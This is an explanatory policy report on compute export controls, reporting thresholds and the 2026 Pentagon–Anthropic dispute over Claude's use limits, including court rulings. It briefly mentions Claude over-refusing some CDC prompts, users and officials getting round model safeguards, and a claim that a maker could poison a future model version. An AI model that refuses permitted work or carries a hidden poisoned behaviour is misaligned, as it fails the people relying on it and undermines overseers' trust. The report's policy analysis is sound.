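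The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the rules now in force. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

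An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for significant computing at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s. A Blackwell chip has a TPP of about 40,000, so about 300 of them reach the threshold. That is just over four racks of the kind Megaspeed seems to have ordered.

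The requirement also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting significant capacity to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site shows its visitors.

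Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including any Chinese ownership. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its ultimate parent is American, in which case they only have to report the sale. A sale to a Singaporean firm like Megaspeed would therefore need the government's permission before the first server arrived.

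American policy still allows some sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips. The Entity List also has gaps. Deutscher relays reports that the Commerce Department's listing of Megaspeed omits a clause that stops most listed firms from buying lower-end graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory.

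The November rule covers exports and transfers of hardware, so it does not create a general duty to report training. A company that rents machines in Texas to a Chinese customer does not export a chip, so the licence requirement does not appear to apply. The legality of remote access before November is also disputed. Morrison Foerster says the bureau made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, which could matter if the government ever brings a case over Megaspeed's contracts.

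### One training programme, four providers

Suppose a law required compute providers to report any customer that used more than 10^26 operations for training. A developer wants to train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations and divides the work among four unrelated providers. Each chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

| Provider | Work | Chips | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First half of base-model training | 10,000 | 60 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
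| B | Second half of base-model training | 10,000 | 60 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| C | Generating practice data | 5,000 | 40 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| D | Reinforcement learning | 8,000 | 50 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Total | | | | 1.6 × 10^26 |

Nobody has to file a report, because the largest share is about half the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters, together with the running totals that training needs, takes up about 12 terabytes. Sending the unfinished model from A to B would take less than three hours over a 10-gigabit connection. A would see a long training run and then a large file leaving, while B would see a large file arriving and then a long training run. Neither would know about the other. C's work would look like answering users' questions.

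If the threshold were 10^25, all four would have to report, and a regulator could add up the totals. The developer could avoid this only by using at least 16 providers, which would be slower and more expensive. If it were 10^24, the developer would need about 160. But 10,000 chips perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours, so the regulator would also receive reports about many ordinary customers.

Adding up the reports works only if the regulator can tell that the four customers are the same company. If the developer rented through four subsidiaries, the providers would have to check and report each one's ultimate owner. It would be simpler to make the developer report its own total and check that against the providers' records. This would expose a developer that lied about a run, but not one that the regulator had never heard of.

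The November 2026 rule has a similar gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centres with different owners, in countries that can import the chips without a licence. Each site would provide about 11 million TPP, just under the threshold. Together the 7,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 17 days. Base training would be inefficient across ten sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Other work would divide more easily, as reinforcement learning did for Cursor and Fireworks.

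The rule does add together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. It is unclear whether ten unrelated sites become linked when a customer connects them. Even if they do, each operator would have to know about the other nine to know that it needed a licence.

### Whether computing is the right place to regulate

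Chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, while anyone can copy data, algorithms and weights. A checkpoint on computing therefore works even against developers that ignore the law, and it works before a dangerous model exists. It also suits a split industry, because a company separate from every other layer still needs a chip supplier.

Better algorithms can weaken this control, as they weaken the legal thresholds for developers. Regulators could keep lowering the reporting threshold to compensate, but it would then cover more ordinary customers. Still, developers also need chips to run a model for millions of users or to keep thousands of AI agents working, so limiting a company's chips restricts what it can do even with an efficient model.

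Another difficulty is the number of small compute providers. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, four or five racks of Blackwell chips cost about $16 million. A provider with only that many racks may have no lawyer who understands export controls, and a front company may choose it for that reason. The government can require chipmakers to refuse to supply firms that do not check their customers, but that returns the job of checking to Nvidia, which says it often cannot identify the end users.

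Chips made in China could undermine the controls altogether. Each restriction gives China another reason to develop its own supply, and Huang argues that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad where the government allows it. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but his argument has some force, since chips designed and made in China never pass an American checkpoint. The Sophgo case suggests that Chinese factories had not caught up by 2024, because Huawei's processor contained a chip from TSMC. If they do catch up, the controls will mostly affect companies in countries that still buy American chips.

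How much privacy customers lose depends on what providers have to report. A count of chip-hours reveals much less than the data or the weights. But a compute provider that also develops models could use it to tell when a rival is about to release a larger one, a risk that Anthropic already sees in its own orders. Lawmakers could require such a provider to send the records only to the government and keep them from its AI staff.

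The power to cut customers off is harder to limit. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex because it saw a risk, without having to prove that either had broken a rule. That may be justified for export controls, since waiting for a conviction would give a smuggler years to keep smuggling. The same standard would be dangerous if officials applied it to a developer they merely disliked. Private companies need even less justification, and Musk has already claimed a similar right over the computing that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

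Requiring compute providers to report developers is safer than letting providers disconnect them. An official can correct a mistaken report, but a developer that wrongly loses its machines may need more than a year to replace them. A law could require providers only to report, and let the government order a disconnection if it gives its reasons and the developer can appeal quickly to a court.

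## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

A model's maker, like a compute provider, may be able to constrain its customers, and in 2026 the Pentagon treated that ability as a security risk. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for two purposes, so the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts. One federal court has since found the designation illegal, and another has upheld a parallel one.

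### Two limits and an ultimatum

Military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

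In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

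Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

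Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

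The $200 million agreement was worth less than Anthropic spent on computing in two days in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors mattered much more. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation.

### What a maker controls after the sale

Michael warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that once it hands over a finished model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Changing Claude means training a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before using. The government offered no evidence against this. The two limits were therefore only contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing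 them or checking that the Pentagon kept them.

A maker normally has more control than this, but how much depends on who runs the model.

| Means of control | The maker hosts the model | A cloud company or the customer hosts a closed model | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Bind the customer, and the maker can see many breaches | Bind the customer, but the maker has to hear of breaches from somebody else | Survive only as licence conditions, often against users the maker cannot identify |
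| Refusals trained into the model | Work, though users sometimes get round them | Work while the customer runs that version unaltered | Work until somebody trains them away |
| Filters and monitoring | Work | Work only if the host runs them | Users can leave them out |
| Changing the model | Possible at any time | The maker can offer a new version, and the customer can decline it | The maker can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
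| Withdrawing access | Immediate | The maker can withhold future versions, but only the host can switch off the current one | Impossible |

Claude Gov belongs in the middle column. It includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Control over the running model moved to the cloud companies and the Pentagon, but Anthropic kept its influence over the next version. That influence matters because models become outdated quickly and the military will want replacements.

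Refusals trained into a model's weights remain wherever the model is used, and they can cause unintended problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. Still, the agency had depended on its supplier to get its work done, whereas with open weights it could have removed the refusals itself.

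### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had invoked two laws, and each led to a different court. Anthropic went to court in California to challenge the designation made under a 2010 procurement law. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government in public. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also found that officials had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no notice or chance to reply. She held that the 2010 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise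 subvert it, did not apply to Anthropic. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use and argued instead that it might secretly poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same with an update, and that only Anthropic's public disagreement set it apart. She also found procedural faults. The Pentagon had never explained why milder measures would not work, and its risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract, although its own rules require one from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin said the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

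The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department had "ample support" for finding Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the judges had suggested in May that unpredictable AI tools and a supplier the government did not trust might be reason enough for such a finding.

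Much of the majority's ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, the majority reasoned that to manipulate can simply mean to control something skilfully, and to deny can mean to decline to allow it. On this reading, motive was irrelevant, and an openly stated restriction could count as a supply-chain risk.

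Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She also objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce terms the department found too restrictive would certainly count as a manipulator. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" support her. The majority can point out that "extract data", on the same list, does not require malice. But the majority's reading stretches the law a long way, since almost every software licence prohibits some uses.

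The appeals court also gave the Pentagon more deference than Lin did. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary nearly unlimited power over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse based this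 on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a suggestive but small sample.

For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude, while other agencies can use it. MeriTalk reported the same division in April, after the first rulings, and added that defence contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Some contractors may stop using it for all work rather than keep the two kinds separate. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* relays advice from the law firm Blank Rome that contractors should consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

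Congress may intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an online account of a July hearing before Lin, mentions a defence bill that would stop officials from designating an American company for declining contract terms. The bill would help Anthropic at the Pentagon only if it also covered the 2018 law.

### The Commerce Department's order

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's limits on use, the Commerce Department decided that Anthropic was not restricting access enough. Within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to both models, reportedly because officials had found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

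The order restricted who could use two finished models, while the export controls on Nvidia and TSMC restrict hardware. It is unclear whether the order also covered foreign citizens inside the United States, whom export law can treat like people abroad. If it did, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality or switch the models off for everyone. That may be why Chow describes the effect as a shutdown.

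The controls lasted less than three weeks. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that the department had lifted them after reviewing its security concerns, and access began to return the next day. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the department never told Anthropic the reason for the order and that the restrictions came after the Pentagon's designation. The timing alone is weak evidence that the two were connected, especially as the White House had been discussing collaboration on an earlier Mythos model in April.

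The order took effect within days because one company, Anthropic, controlled access to the models. If outside cloud companies had hosted copies, the department would have needed their cooperation too, and the order could not have recalled the weights if Anthropic had published them. A government that wants this leverage therefore has reason to prefer that makers keep control of their models, the kind of control the Pentagon objected to.

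### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's best argument is about who answers for military decisions. Voters, Congress and the courts can hold a government to account for how it fights, but voters cannot remove Anthropic's management. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, stresses the uncertainty a military faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander might want to use Claude to defend against incoming missiles but be unsure whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be dangerous when a decision has to be made within minutes.

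This is a good reason not to buy Claude on those terms, but a weaker reason to bar other companies from using it, since Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not address Claude inside a subcontractor's product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this concern was missing from the original risk assessment and that existing rules already limited subcontracting with excluded firms. But the concern is real, and it grows as more firms stand between the model's maker and the military.

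Anthropic's case for the limits rests on its expertise and its potential liability. Its engineers have studied how Claude fails, and a buyer's tests may miss rare errors that matter greatly when a weapon fires without human approval. A maker that courts can hold liable for foreseeable misuse also has a reasonable claim to rule out the uses it considers most dangerous. But expertise supports the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit, which is mostly a judgment about what the law should permit. Anthropic is entitled to refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but that does not make it the right body to set national surveillance policy.

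Fixing the limits before the sale would make the two sides' concerns easier to reconcile. A contract could define the prohibited uses precisely, let the military apply those definitions during an operation, and send disputes to an arbitrator afterwards. It could also require the maker to keep supplying the current version for six months after either side ended the deal, about as long as the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude. Anthropic would keep its limits, and commanders would not need to call the company during an operation.

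### More firms between the maker and the military

Further separation of AI into layers would make this conflict more common. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a closed base model for the army and runs it in a cloud company's data centre. Hegseth's rule requires the contractor to offer the model for any lawful use, so the contractor needs unrestricted rights from the base model's maker and the cloud company. If either prohibits autonomous weapons, the contractor cannot comply with both the prohibition and Hegseth's rule. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the firm that imposed the limit could be the supply-chain risk, even if it had never dealt with the Pentagon.

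A contractor could avoid the problem by starting from open weights with a permissive licence, such as some of Nvidia's. No upstream developer could then refuse a use or withdraw the model, which would satisfy the Pentagon, but the contractor would be working without the people who know most about how the base model fails. If the military buys only from makers that set no limits, the makers most worried about misuse will have the least influence over its systems.

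Distance from customers also makes it harder for a maker to find out how they use its model. One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported the operation. Anthropic took no action and told the Pentagon that it had no objection. In a chain of separate firms, asking the next company is often the only way to learn about a problem. If officials treat such questions as evidence of disloyalty, suppliers will stop asking them.

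If frontier AI split into layers, Anthropic's approach would require each firm to pass the limits on to the next. Its terms already reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and each additional layer adds a company that can misread the terms or decline to enforce them. A maker that cares about limits would then have good reason to stay integrated, hosting its own models and selling directly to users.

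A law against particular military uses would bind the Pentagon regardless of who trained the model or where it ran. Congress could require human approval before an AI system kills, or a warrant before one assembles a profile of an American. Such laws would also leave both decisions to the elected institutions that Hegseth said should make them. Until Congress passes them, the Pentagon will largely make these decisions if its contracts allow "any lawful use", and suppliers it cannot easily replace will make them if the contracts set limits.
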